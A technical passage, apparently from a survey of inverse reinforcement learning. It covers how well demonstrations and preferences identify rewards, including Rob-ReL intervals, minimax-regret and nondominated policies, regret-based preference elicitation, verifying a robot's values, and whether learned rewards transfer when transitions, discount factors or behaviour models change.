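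The programs require a complete list of states. For environments with too many states to list, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* represents R and v with neural networks and replaces the constraints with penalties evaluated on sampled data. The learned reward may then violate some constraints slightly, so a minimum of zero found this way would not prove dominance.

### Rob-ReL

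Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the same two numbers to estimate how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, accepts three kinds of feedback:

- a demonstration by somebody who loses at most a known amount t compared with the best policy;
- a comparison in which the person says that one trajectory is at least as good as another;
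- a comparison of two policies, for example when the person has watched two other agents and says whose behaviour they prefer.

Each piece of feedback can come from a different environment, provided the states, the actions and the length of a run are the same.

The true difference in return could be anywhere from m to M. Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, (m + M)/2, which is wrong by at most half the width of the interval. Any other estimate has a worse guarantee, because it is further from one of the two ends. Lazzati and Metelli call this half-width the uninformativeness of the feedback for this question. A yes-or-no test of whether the evidence is sufficient, such as comparing invariance partitions, would not distinguish an interval of width 0.01 from one of width 1.

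Rob-ReL estimates from recorded runs how often each policy takes each action in each state. For demonstrations, it also explores the environment to learn the transition probabilities, which it needs to compute the best possible return there and so limit the demonstrator's loss. It then searches for m and M separately. Each search starts from the zero reward and changes it in small steps that lower the difference in return (for m) or raise it (for M), with growing penalties on any constraint that the reward violates.

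The guarantee requires some reward to satisfy every constraint with a margin of at least ξ. In that case, with high probability, the midpoint's error is at most half the true width plus ε, and the reported half-width is within ε of the true one. The number of recorded runs per policy that is enough for this grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and H is the length of a run. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many runs. The margin condition also rules out a demonstrator declared to be exactly optimal, since nobody can lose less than nothing. The observer has to allow every demonstrator some loss.

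Rob-ReL can't prove that one policy is strictly better than another. The zero reward satisfies all three kinds of constraint, so m is never above zero and M is never below it. Dominance means that m is exactly zero, but an observer working with estimated quantities can establish only that m is close to zero, and therefore that π is worse than π′ by at most a small amount.

In the illustrative experiment, a car drives along a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it, which a simulated person called Alice values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Rob-ReL had to estimate how much she prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. The true answer is 0.39. Rob-ReL received six pieces of feedback consistent with Alice's reward: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three of trajectories. It returned an interval from −0.62 to 1.02, so its estimate was 0.2,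 with an error of at most 0.82. A program that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by up to 1.64. Because the interval includes both positive and negative values, the feedback doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers. It also doesn't make one feasible reward more likely than another, so the fact that most of the interval is positive is not evidence that the true difference is positive.

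### Policies that could still be best

Regan and Boutilier studied the same kind of problem between 2009 and 2011, under the name imprecise-reward MDPs. These are MDPs in which linear inequalities define a bounded set of possible rewards. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010), they define the pairwise maximum regret of a policy f against a policy g as

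PMR(f, g) = max (g − f) · R, over all feasible R,

with f and g standing for the occupancy measures. This is the most that somebody could lose by following f instead of g, so f dominates g exactly when PMR(f, g) is at most zero. The maximum regret of f is its largest pairwise regret against any policy, and a minimax-regret policy makes this number as small as possible.

Comparing two given policies takes one small linear program for each direction. Finding a minimax-regret policy is much harder, because its regret depends on every possible rival. Huan Xu and Shie Mannor showed in 2009 that the problem is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast in all cases. But the rival that causes the greatest regret is always optimal for some feasible reward, so the search only needs to consider policies with this property, which Regan and Boutilier call nondominated.

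Their πWitness algorithm lists these policies. It starts with the optimal policy for any one feasible reward. For each policy on the list, it considers every departure of the form "take action a in state s, then follow the policy", and solves a linear program to look for a witness, which is a feasible reward under which the departure does better than everything on the list. If it finds one, it adds the optimal policy for that reward to the list, and it continues until no departure has a witness. The list is then complete, because a policy that isn't optimal for a reward can be improved by changing what it does in a single state.

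The length of the list depends mainly on the reward dimension, which is the number of independent numbers that define the reward. In random environments with 64 states, Regan and Boutilier found the following averages over 20 runs:

| Reward dimension | Policies on the list | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

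With the reward dimension fixed at 2, the list grew only from 3 to 11 policies as the number of states rose from 4 to 64. The counts also depend on how researchers generate the random environments. Oh and Kim (2011), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, found 10,697 policies on average with 64 states and a reward dimension of 4. Each listed policy is optimal in its own region of reward space, and these regions have flat boundaries. Their algorithm crosses each boundary into the neighbouring region and records the policy there, so its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the list.

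An incomplete list of policies is often good enough. If the best listed policy is within ε of optimal under every feasible reward, a policy chosen with that list has a maximum regret within 2ε of the smallest possible. In environments with 256 states, a list of 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%.

The word "nondominated" can mislead, because a policy on this list can still be dominated in the dominance order. For the person who chose a, outcome a strictly dominates b, but b is still on the list because it ties with a under the feasible reward (4, 4, 0). Oh and Kim avoid this by listing only policies that are better than all others under some feasible reward, so their list for this person contains only a.

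A policy missing from Regan and Boutilier's list is always dominated, but sometimes only by a mixture. Suppose we know that the rewards for a, b and c are (4, 1, 0), (0, 1, 4) or a weighted average of the two. Then b is never best, since a or c is always worth at least 2. Neither a nor c dominates b, because each is worth 0 under one of the rewards. A coin flip between a and c does dominate b, because it is worth 2 under all of them.

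### Rules for choosing between incomparable policies

When somebody has to act and the best candidates are incomparable, they need a rule that goes beyond the evidence. Suppose we know that a person prefers a to b and b to c, and that they would rather have b than a 20% chance of a with c otherwise. If c is worth 0 and a is worth 1, then b is worth between 0.2 and 1. We have to give them either b or a coin flip between a and c, which is worth 0.5. So b could be worth up to 0.3 less than the coin flip or up to 0.5 more.

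Maximin picks the policy with the best worst case. The coin flip is worth 0.5 whatever the person's reward, and b could be worth as little as 0.2, so maximin picks the coin flip. This result depends on setting c to 0 and a to 1 in every feasible reward. If we instead shift each reward so that b is worth 0, which is only potential shaping at the starting state, the coin flip could be worth −0.5, so maximin picks b. We can never tell from the person's choices which zero point is right. If the set contains the zero reward and no negative ones, every policy has the same worst case of 0, and maximin ranks them all equally.

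Minimax regret compares policies only within the same reward, so the zero point cancels. It picks b, which can lose at most 0.3, over the coin flip, which can lose 0.5. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves that the best rule without randomisation is to give a treatment when the midpoint of the interval of possible effects is positive and withhold it when the midpoint is negative. If randomisation is possible and the interval contains zero, mixing the two options lowers the worst-case loss further. Here, choosing b with probability 5/8 limits the average loss to about 0.19.

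The scale of the rewards still matters. If we double all the rewards of the person who values b at 0.2, their loss from getting b instead of the coin flip rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and minimax regret picks the coin flip. For this reason, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, criticise worst-case methods that keep only rewards between −1 and 1. Regret would be infinite without some bound, but it is unclear what bias this one introduces.

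They prefer to minimise the average loss over the feasible set. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the lowest average loss is the one with the highest return under the average reward function, or centroid. If all positions of b between 0.2 and 1 have equal weight, their average is 0.6, and b beats the coin flip.

The weights are hard to choose. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others. If we draw the four rewards of the two-state world uniformly from that range, "always 0", "always 1" and "swap" are each optimal 28.7% of the time, but "stay" is optimal only 13.9% of the time, because it requires both states to be about equally worth staying in. Lazzati and Metelli instead bound the optimal values and the shortfalls, and give equal weight to all rewards within those bounds. In the two-state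 world, this makes every deterministic policy equally likely to be optimal, but it may not do so in an environment with different transitions.

With these weights the centroid has a simple formula for each model of behaviour:

- For an optimal demonstrator, the reward is 1 for the action they take in each state they visit and 0 for the other actions there. In a state they never visit, all actions get the same reward.
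- For a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, it is ln π(a | s), the logarithm of the action's probability.
- For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, it is the logarithm of the action's probability divided by that of the most likely action.

For the person who always takes a, the centroid is (1, 0, 0), which is also the reward that Ng and Russell's margin heuristic selects. For the maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, the centroid is the reward given by Cao and colleagues' formula when v = 0. If the model of behaviour is correct, planning with a centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is also optimal under the true reward.

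A Bayesian observer starts with a prior probability for each reward and updates it with the data. The posterior concentrates on the feasible set, but the data are equally likely under every reward in that set, so the relative probabilities of those rewards stay the same as in the prior. If the observer knows from other people that b tends to lie around 0.4, they give this person the coin flip. Relying on other people is reasonable if they are similar to this person, but if they are not, more evidence of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

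| Rule | Choice in the example | What it adds to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin, with c at 0 and a at 1 | Coin flip | A zero point and a scale for each reward |
| Minimax regret, no randomisation | b | A scale for each reward |
| Minimax regret, randomisation allowed | b in 5 cases out of 8 | A scale for each reward |
| Average reward, equal weights | b | A scale, and weights that nobody measured |
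| Bayesian posterior, average 0.4 | Coin flip | A scale and a prior |

None of these rules ever scores a policy above one that dominates it, and they differ only when neither policy dominates the other. Minimax regret seems the most defensible choice when there is no good information about how likely the rewards are, because it adds the fewest assumptions. It would waste a well-founded prior.

Developers of language models face the same choice when they train a model on a learned reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies minimax regret to all rewards within a distance δ of the learned one. As δ increases, the policy follows the learned reward less closely and hedges more against errors in it. δ plays the same part as the scale in the example.

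### Questions that close the important gaps

Often the observer can ask another question instead of relying on a rule. Asking whether the person prefers b or the coin flip is enough to decide between them. Asking whether b's value is above 0.6 would halve the remaining interval, but if the answer is no, the value lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and the decision is still open.

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use minimax regret to find questions that matter for the decision. Each question asks whether the reward for one action in one state is at least some number. They suggest posing it as a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. One strategy asks about the reward with the widest remaining interval. The other multiplies each interval's width by how often the minimax-regret policy, or its most damaging rival, takes that action in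 that state, and asks about the reward with the largest product. Under both strategies, the answer cuts the chosen interval in half.

They tested the strategies with simulated answers in random environments with 10 states and 5 actions, which have 50 unknown rewards. The regret-based strategy reduced the maximum regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, which proved its policy optimal. At that point 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, measured by the total width of the intervals. Always asking about the widest interval had reduced the uncertainty to 15.6%, but it lowered regret more slowly. So an observer can identify the best policy while most of the ranking below it is still undetermined. In a second test, on dividing computing resources between two servers, the regret-based strategy needed questions about only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs to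 bring regret almost to zero.

Each answer also shortens the list of policies that could be optimal. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), Regan and Boutilier replace the policies that answers rule out with new ones where the list's error is greatest. They tested this on a simulated system that prompts people with dementia through everyday tasks such as handwashing. The designer has to weigh finishing the task against delays and the intrusiveness of prompts, a trade-off with 12 unknown numbers. With a list that changed between questions, the bound on regret fell to 20% of its initial level after about 12 questions and to zero after about 60. With a fixed list of similar size, the bound stopped falling at about 18%.

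*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same idea to choose which pairs of trajectories people should compare. It takes one trajectory from a trusted reference policy and the other from the policy that is best under the current reward. If both policies could still be optimal given the answers so far, and the pair is nearly as informative as the most informative available pair, the bound on total regret during learning is within a constant factor of the bound for that pair.

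*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values* (2026) notes that regret measures how much could still be lost after each answer, but doesn't limit in advance how many answers will be needed. Regret can also be small for one set of options even if the observer hasn't learned the person's values accurately, so it may be larger for another set.

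### Testing a robot's values

Sometimes a person knows their own reward and wants to check whether a robot shares it. Brown and colleagues propose a short list of questions that the tester can put to any robot, which they compare to a driving test. They assume that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features, so the strict inequalities described earlier become conditions on the robot's weights, one for every combination of a state, an optimal action and a suboptimal action.

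Most of these inequalities follow from the others, and linear programs can remove the redundant ones. For a human with the reward (4, 3, 0), the test doesn't compare b with c, so a robot with the reward (4, 0, 3) passes. Passing the test is enough only if the robot will always obtain its best outcome.

A tester with access to the robot's weights needs only one question. If the tester can only ask for the reward of individual states, solving for the weights takes at most as many questions as there are features. If the robot can only state preferences between trajectories, each answer gives one inequality on the weights. In a small grid world with rewards of 50 for the goal, −1 for an ordinary cell and −50 for water, two preference questions were enough. One checked that the robot would rather reach the goal than cross more ordinary cells, and the other that it would rather cross ordinary cells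 than water.

Exact verification is impossible if the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given state. The robot may give the right answer but sometimes act differently there, or rate a wrong action as equally good.

Brown and colleagues also tried the harder case in which the human can't write down their reward. In a driving simulator, they collected up to 100 preferences between trajectories from a simulated human and removed the redundant ones. One of the resulting tests had six questions and classified every robot reward in the evaluation correctly. A pilot study with preferences from real people reached 72% accuracy.

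In another result, the tester can build environments and see the robot's entire policy in each. Two environments are then enough to check whether the robot is close to optimal in every environment with the same states and human reward. Learning the robot's reward to a given precision takes a number of such observations that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. The check takes fewer observations because it only has to establish whether the robot's reward is close enough to the human's, not what the robot's reward is. It still assumes that the robot acts optimally for some reward.

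## What survives when the environment changes

The observer may want to use a learned reward in an environment other than the one that supplied the evidence. For example, an engineer may learn a reward in a simulator and then use it to train a robot in a real building, or an economist may want to predict people's choices after a change in the law. Two rewards that rank all policies alike in one environment can rank them differently in another, because S′-redistribution depends on the transition probabilities and potential shaping depends on the discount factor.

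### New transition probabilities

Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for arriving in either state, and another gives 100 for A and −98 for B. Both have an expected value of 1, so every policy has the same expected return under both. If the probability of A rises to 90%, the first reward still has an expected value of 1, but the second has 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 98 = 80.2.

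Any other number is possible too. Let x and y be the rewards for A and B. We know from the evidence that ½x + ½y = 1, and we can add the equation 0.9x + 0.1y = L for any L. The two equations always have a solution, because two different lists of probabilities are never multiples of each other. For L = −50, the solution is x = −62.75 and y = 64.75.

Skalse and colleagues generalised this argument into a theorem. Suppose the transition probabilities change from τ₁ to τ₂, and let L(s, a) be any function of states and actions. For any true reward, some reward differs from it only by S′-redistribution under τ₁ and has an expected value of exactly L(s, a) under τ₂, for every state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ. If the change affects every action in every state, the learned reward's expected values in the new environment could be anything. The theorem applies to optimal, Boltzmann-rational and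 maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators, because redistribution doesn't change how any of them behave.

Skalse and Abate prove that, whatever the demonstrator does, some pairs of rewards that fit its behaviour have a STARC distance arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum, in the new environment. This holds even if the transition probabilities change only slightly, and for only one action in one state. The reward for that action can be so large in one member of the pair, and so negative in the other, that it outweighs all other rewards.

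One example is a grid whose edges wrap around. In training, the floor is slippery, so an agent that moves right lands to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right with equal probability. The other moves slip in the same way. In the new environment, the floor is dry and every move succeeds. The following two rewards are equivalent on the slippery floor.

| Step | First reward | Second reward |
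|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 3 | −3 |
| Diagonally to the right | 0 | 3 |
| Straight left | −3 | 3 |
| Diagonally to the left | 0 | −3 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, both reward functions give an average of 1 for moving right, −1 for moving left and 0 for moving up or down. On the dry floor, moving right is best under the first and moving left is best under the second.

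A small change in the odds can shift the expected value this much only if the rewards can be extreme. When the odds go from 50/50 to 51/49, the expected value reaches 80.2 only if the rewards are 3,961 and −3,959. If we know that every reward lies between −10 and 10, the new expected value must be between 0.82 and 1.18. An observer who can justify a bound like this can therefore predict the new expected value much more precisely than the theorems suggest.

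Noisy comparisons of full trajectories avoid the problem in a different way, because they determine everything about the reward except shaping and the rewards of steps that never occur. If the discount factor stays the same, a reward learned this way carries over to any environment where the agent takes only steps that were reachable in the old one.

### A new discount factor

Shaping that preserves an agent's ranking of behaviour at one discount factor can change the ranking at another. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent can go straight to its destination or stop at a middle state. Raising the reward for the first leg of the detour by γ₁X and lowering the reward for the second leg by X does not change the detour's value for an agent with discount factor γ₁, but changes it by (γ₁ − γ₂)X for an agent with discount factor γ₂. With γ₁ = 0.9, γ₂ = 0.8 and X = 100, the detour's value rises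 by 10 for the second agent.

In general, suppose the shaping uses γ₁ and the agent discounts with γ₂. The shaping terms along a trajectory then add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂)[Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …].

The agent behaves as if it received an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) every time it entered state s′.

In the two-state world, the original reward is 1 for each step that ends in state 1, and the shaped reward, with entries 0, 3, −4 and −1, is equivalent to it at γ = ½. At γ = 0.9, shaping adds a net (0.5 − 0.9) × 4 = −1.6 for each arrival in state 1, which outweighs the original 1. "Always 0" is then the best policy under the shaped reward, while "always 1" is still the best under the original. The best policy under the shaped reward switches once γ exceeds ¾.

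Skalse and Abate also prove a version of their theorem on transition probabilities for changes in the discount factor. If the evidence leaves shaping undetermined, then for any new discount factor the rewards that fit the evidence can disagree about the optimal policies, and their STARC distance can again be as close to 1 as we like. The only exceptions are environments in which the agent's actions never affect the next state, so the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

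### Rewards that depend only on the state and action

The theorem that the learned reward can be arbitrary relies on rewards that depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues point out that redistribution can't change anything if the reward depends only on the state and the action. Whether we can assume this depends on the person. We can always rewrite a next-state reward as a state–action reward by adding extra states to the model, but then the observer also needs data on those states.

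Shaping still causes trouble. A next-state reward can include the potential of the state where the agent actually arrives, so the shaping adjusts by itself when the transitions change. A state–action reward can include only the average potential, calculated with the old probabilities. In the new environment, this leaves an error of

γ Σ (τ₁(s′ | s, a) − τ₂(s′ | s, a))Φ(s′), summed over s′.

Suppose that in the two-state world the true reward is 1 for each use of action 1, wherever it leads. Shaping it with Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = −8 gives

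R(0, 0) = 0, R(0, 1) = −3, R(1, 0) = 8, R(1, 1) = 5.

In the old environment, this reward also makes "always 1" optimal. From state 0, the agent gets a reward of −3 for moving to state 1 and then 5 at every step. If the move instead fails half the time, an agent in state 0 has an expected return under the learned reward of −0.67 if it keeps trying and 0 if it stays. So a program that optimises the learned reward never leaves state 0, and gets a true return of 0 instead of 2.

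Shaping can cause fewer kinds of error than redistribution can. With 10 states and 4 actions, redistribution could change all 40 expected rewards independently if all the transition probabilities changed. Shaping has only 10 free numbers, and one of them only adds a constant to every reward. But the other nine can be any size, so the STARC distance between feasible rewards can still come arbitrarily close to 1 unless shaping in the old environment is also shaping in the new one.

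Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) consider demonstrators who give every action positive probability, as under maximum causal entropy. They prove that the learned reward leads to the right behaviour after any small change in the transition probabilities, and under any limits on the agent's behaviour, if and only if the evidence determines the reward up to a constant.

One way to reach that point is to assume still more about the reward. If it depends only on the state, the two-state world allows no shaping except by a constant, because any other potential would reward the two actions differently. More generally, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observer can recover it exactly when no nonzero combination of the features equals a shaping term. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can check this condition with a matrix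 calculation. The condition can fail even for state-only rewards. If the environment moves through its states in the same way whatever the agent does, every state-only reward is shaping, and the agent's behaviour carries no information about the reward.

### Which comparisons between policies carry over

Assume again that rewards depend on the state and the action, and have no bound on their size. Let d = η − η′ be the difference between the occupancy measures of policies π and π′ in the new environment. Then π dominates π′ there if d · R ≥ 0 for every reward R that fits the old evidence.

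If R fits the behaviour of an optimal or noisy demonstrator, so does R plus any multiple of a shaping term u from the old environment. If d · u is not zero, a large multiple makes the difference in return as positive or as negative as we like, so the policies are incomparable. Dominance therefore requires d · u = 0 for every old shaping term, which means that

For every state s′, Σₐ d(s′, a) = γ Σ τ₁(s′ | s, a)d(s, a), where the sum on the right runs over all s and a.

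These are the flow equations of the old environment. The starting probabilities are missing because they cancel in the difference. The difference d automatically satisfies the same equations with τ₂ in place of τ₁, because both policies act in the new environment. Subtracting one set from the other leaves

Σ (τ₁(s′ | s, a) − τ₂(s′ | s, a))d(s, a) = 0 for every state s′.

Only state–action pairs whose transition probabilities have changed contribute to this sum. It is zero if the two policies use each changed pair equally often. Otherwise it is zero only if the contributions cancel, which almost never happens for two policies picked at random. If rewards can also depend on the next state, each changed pair could have any expected reward, so cancellation isn't enough and the policies have to use every changed pair equally often.

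If the equations hold, the test from the old environment can be used to compare π and π′. For an optimal demonstrator, π must not use any unused pair more often than π′ does. The table applies this test to the two-state world when the demonstrator always takes action 1 and the move from state 0 to state 1 starts to fail half the time.

| Policy | Use of the changed pair (action 1 in state 0) | Policies it dominated before | Policies it dominates now |
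|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.67 | All the others | None |
| Stay | 0 | Always 0 | Always 0 |
| Swap | 1.2 | None | None |
| Always 0 | 0 | None | None |

The observer could compare four of the six pairs of policies before the change and can compare only one now. Even the demonstrator's policy can no longer be compared with any other. "Stay" still dominates "always 0" because neither policy uses the changed state-action pair, so both behave as they did before. In general, the old order survives among policies that avoid everything that has changed.

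If the discount factor changes, then by the same derivation the ranking of two policies is guaranteed to survive only if one visits each state as often as the other does. In the two-state world, "stay" and "swap" are the only pair that meets this condition. Someone who has watched a noisy demonstrator knows the reward up to shaping, and so can still rank that pair. Someone who has watched the optimal demonstrator could not rank them even before the change.

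This exact order makes small changes look as bad as large ones. The two linear programs from the previous section are more useful here, and they combine the old environment's constraints on the reward with the new occupancy measures. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. When the move fails half the time, "always 1" could be worse than "stay" by at most 0.17 or better by as much as 1. When it fails 2% of the time, "always 1" could be worse by at most 0.005. So if rewards are bounded, an observer who tolerates a small error can keep the old comparisons after a small enough change.

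### Changes that leave predictions intact

After some changes to the environment, behaviour can still be predicted even when the evidence leaves the reward ambiguous. Economists call behaviour under changed conditions a counterfactual. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues worked out when data from a dynamic discrete choice model identify a counterfactual without identifying the payoffs.

When we know a noisy demonstrator's reward up to shaping, all feasible rewards predict the same behaviour after the environment changes, as long as shaping in the old environment is still shaping in the new one.

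| Change | Can the observer predict the new behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Different starting states | Yes |
| A known amount added to some rewards | Yes |
| Removal of an action | Yes |
| Some unknown rewards multiplied by a known factor | Usually not |
| Different transition probabilities | Usually not |
| A different discount factor | Usually not |

A cut in the Danish car tax belongs in the second row if the observer knows what the money is worth to buyers in units of reward. The observer can then add that amount to the learned reward for buying a car. If the learned reward differed from the true one by a shaping term before the cut, it differs by the same term afterwards.

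Multiplying rewards, by contrast, can make equivalent rewards disagree. Suppose somebody doubles the reward for taking action 1 in state 0 of the two-state world. The original reward for that action rises from 1 to 2 and the shaped one from 3 to 6, so the two no longer rank all behaviour the same way.

Removing an action doesn't change the shaping terms for the remaining actions. An observer who knows the noise model can therefore predict how often a noisy chooser will take b when outcome a sells out. The observer can't make this prediction for an optimal chooser who has always taken a.

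An observer who doesn't know about a rule can also mispredict behaviour once the rule is lifted. Suppose Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's maximum-causal-entropy agent would take the better of two actions 88% of the time, but a rule caps this at 75%. The observer infers a gap of 1.1 between the rewards instead of 2, and so predicts 75% rather than 88% when the rule no longer applies.

### Watching the same person in several environments

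An observer who expects the environment to change can watch the agent in more than one environment. Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments in which to watch an optimal agent, and each environment adds inequalities that the reward must satisfy. For noisy agents, Cao and colleagues found that observing two environments with the same reward can be enough to determine that reward up to a constant.

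Behaviour in one environment determines the reward up to that environment's shaping terms, so behaviour in two environments determines it up to the shaping terms they share. In the two-state world, staying in either state works the same way in the original version and the version with the faulty move, so a shared term must come from the same potential Φ in both. The term must also be equal for the original and faulty moves, so ½Φ(1) = ¼Φ(0) + ¼Φ(1), which gives Φ(0) = Φ(1). Behaviour in the two versions therefore determines the reward up to an additive constant.

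Rolland and colleagues (2022) stated the general condition as a matrix rank. Let E and P be matrices with one row for each state–action pair and one column for each state. E has a 1 in the column of the present state, and P holds the probabilities of the next state. The columns of E − γP span the shaping terms. For two environments with transition matrices P₁ and P₂, the reward is known up to a constant exactly when

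rank [E − γP₁, E − γP₂] = 2|S| − 1.

With 10 states, each environment has a 10-dimensional set of shaping terms. Both sets contain the constants, so the rank can be at most 19. Earlier researchers found that randomly generated pairs of environments always passed the test. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explained this by proving that any pair that fails has pairs arbitrarily close to it that pass.

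Cao and colleagues also showed that observing behaviour under two discount factors can determine the reward up to a constant, as it does in the two-state world with γ = ½ and γ = 0.9. An experimenter can't make somebody more or less patient, but can change the probability that the task ends after each step, which has the same effect on how much later rewards count.

These results rely on strong assumptions. The person must have the same reward in every environment and choose according to a known model of noise, and the observer must know the person's exact choice probabilities.

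### Passing the rank test is not enough

With limited data, an observer can only look for a reward under which the person's behaviour is nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where this fails badly even though the rank condition holds.

The world has two states and two actions, the true reward is 1 for each step in state 1, and γ = 0.9. In the first environment, the next state is state 0 with probability ¾ whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is ¼, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it to ¼ + β. The two environments pass the rank test for every positive β. But if β is tiny, the agent's choices hardly matter in either environment, so an agent that prefers state 1 behaves almost exactly like one that prefers state 0. The negative of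 the true reward therefore fits both sets of choices almost perfectly. In a third environment, the agent can decide whether to stay in state 1. A program that optimises the negated reward there loses about 4.8 in total discounted reward, which can be at most 10.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with the principal angles between the two sets of shaping terms. When two lines cross at a narrow angle, a small error in either line can move the crossing point a long way, and sampling error in the shaping sets has a similar effect. If at least two environments differ enough by this measure, and the behaviour in each is nearly optimal under the learned reward, that reward works well under any transition probabilities.

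Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that evidence from a single environment is enough when the transition probabilities change only slightly. Skalse and Abate found that even the smallest change could be disastrous, but they made different assumptions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider state–action rewards from a bounded set and tolerate a small loss. Skalse and Abate allow next-state rewards of any size, and they standardise rewards before comparing them, so a mistake does not count as small just because the rewards are small.

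### Choosing the next environment

Demonstrations cost money, so it matters which environments the observer picks. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or a surface's friction, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who has a fixed list of environments and, after each batch of demonstrations, chooses the environment for the next.

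Their method measures the information in an environment by how strongly the best noisy policy responds to small changes in the reward. Shaping terms produce no response, so demonstrations there say nothing about them, however many the observer collects. The method has two stages:

1. Go through all the environments in turn until the estimated reward is reliable enough to guide the choice.
2. From then on, ask for demonstrations in the environment that would add most to what the observer already knows.

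The second stage works because the loss from using the learned reward in an environment is at most a constant times the information still to be gained there, and the constant is the same for all environments. This bound is therefore largest in the environment with the most information left to gain.

After n rounds, the greatest loss in any environment on the list is proportional to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, and this rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are. The same rate holds for an environment not on the list, but there may be an additional error that more data can't remove. In the experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

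The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator follows the maximum-causal-entropy model with a known level of noise. If the assumed noise level is wrong, the guarantee still holds, with an extra error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of the model. The theoretical length of the first stage depends on the unknown reward and is very conservative, and a much shorter first stage was enough in the experiments.

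## What happens when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong

Every feasible set depends on a model of how reward leads to behaviour. If the model is wrong, the true reward can lie outside the set, and all the rewards inside it can agree on a false comparison.

Suppose somebody's true reward for a, b and c is (3, 4, 0), but they always take a out of habit. An observer who assumes optimal choice concludes that r_a ≥ r_b and r_a ≥ r_c, which rules out the true reward. The resulting dominance order ranks getting a for certain above getting b for certain, although the person would be better off with b. Watching for longer doesn't help, because every further choice of a is consistent with the assumption of optimal choice.

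Many of the other comparisons are still correct. The order ranks one lottery above another if the first gives neither b nor c more often. Moving probability from b to a lowers this person's expected reward by 1 per unit, and moving it from c to a raises it by 3. The ranking is therefore wrong when more than three quarters of the extra probability of a comes from b. For random lotteries this proportion is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a quarter of the rankings are wrong.

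The observer's beliefs about the menu are part of the model too. If b was sold out, a person with the reward (3, 4, 0) sensibly takes a, but an observer who thinks b was available draws the same false conclusion. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that errors about the menu can be catastrophic.

### Wrong models that do no harm

In their 2023 paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the assumed model are harmless. Let f be the assumed model and g the person's actual way of choosing, each of which maps a reward to a policy. With unlimited data, the observer sees g(R\*), where R\* is the true reward, and infers some reward R_h with f(R_h) = g(R\*). The error is harmless if R_h always shares with R\* whatever the observer needs, such as the optimal policies or the whole policy order.

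Suppose f would be good enough if it were correct, and can account for every policy that g produces. The error is then harmless exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R,

where t is a change of reward that preserves what the observer needs. In other words, the person has to act as the model predicts for an equivalent reward. If they do, then f(R_h) = f(t(R\*)), so R_h is equivalent to t(R\*) and therefore to R\*. Conversely, if the error is harmless, we can define t(R) as any reward that the observer might infer from a person whose reward is R.

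If a noisy chooser with β = 1 has a habit that works like a bonus of ½ on a, and their true reward for (a, b, c) is (1.79, 1.10, 0), they choose as if it were (2.29, 1.10, 0). An observer who ignores the habit still correctly identifies a as the best outcome, but places b 48% of the way from c to a instead of 61%, and so wrongly ranks a coin flip between a and c above b. If the true reward is (1.5, 1.8, 0), the same habit makes the observer identify a as the best outcome when it is actually b.

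Applying the condition to the three standard models gives these results.

| Assumed model | It gives the right optimal policies if the person | It gives the right policy order if the person |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | is Boltzmann-rational with any precision β |
| Maximum causal entropy | acts as the model predicts for some reward with the same optimal policies | fits the model with any weight on randomness |
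| Optimal, taking every best action | fits the model exactly | never, apart from trivial environments |

The optimality model tolerates no error because it predicts only the set of best actions. Any change t to the reward that preserves the optimal policies leaves this prediction unchanged, so f(t(R)) = f(R).

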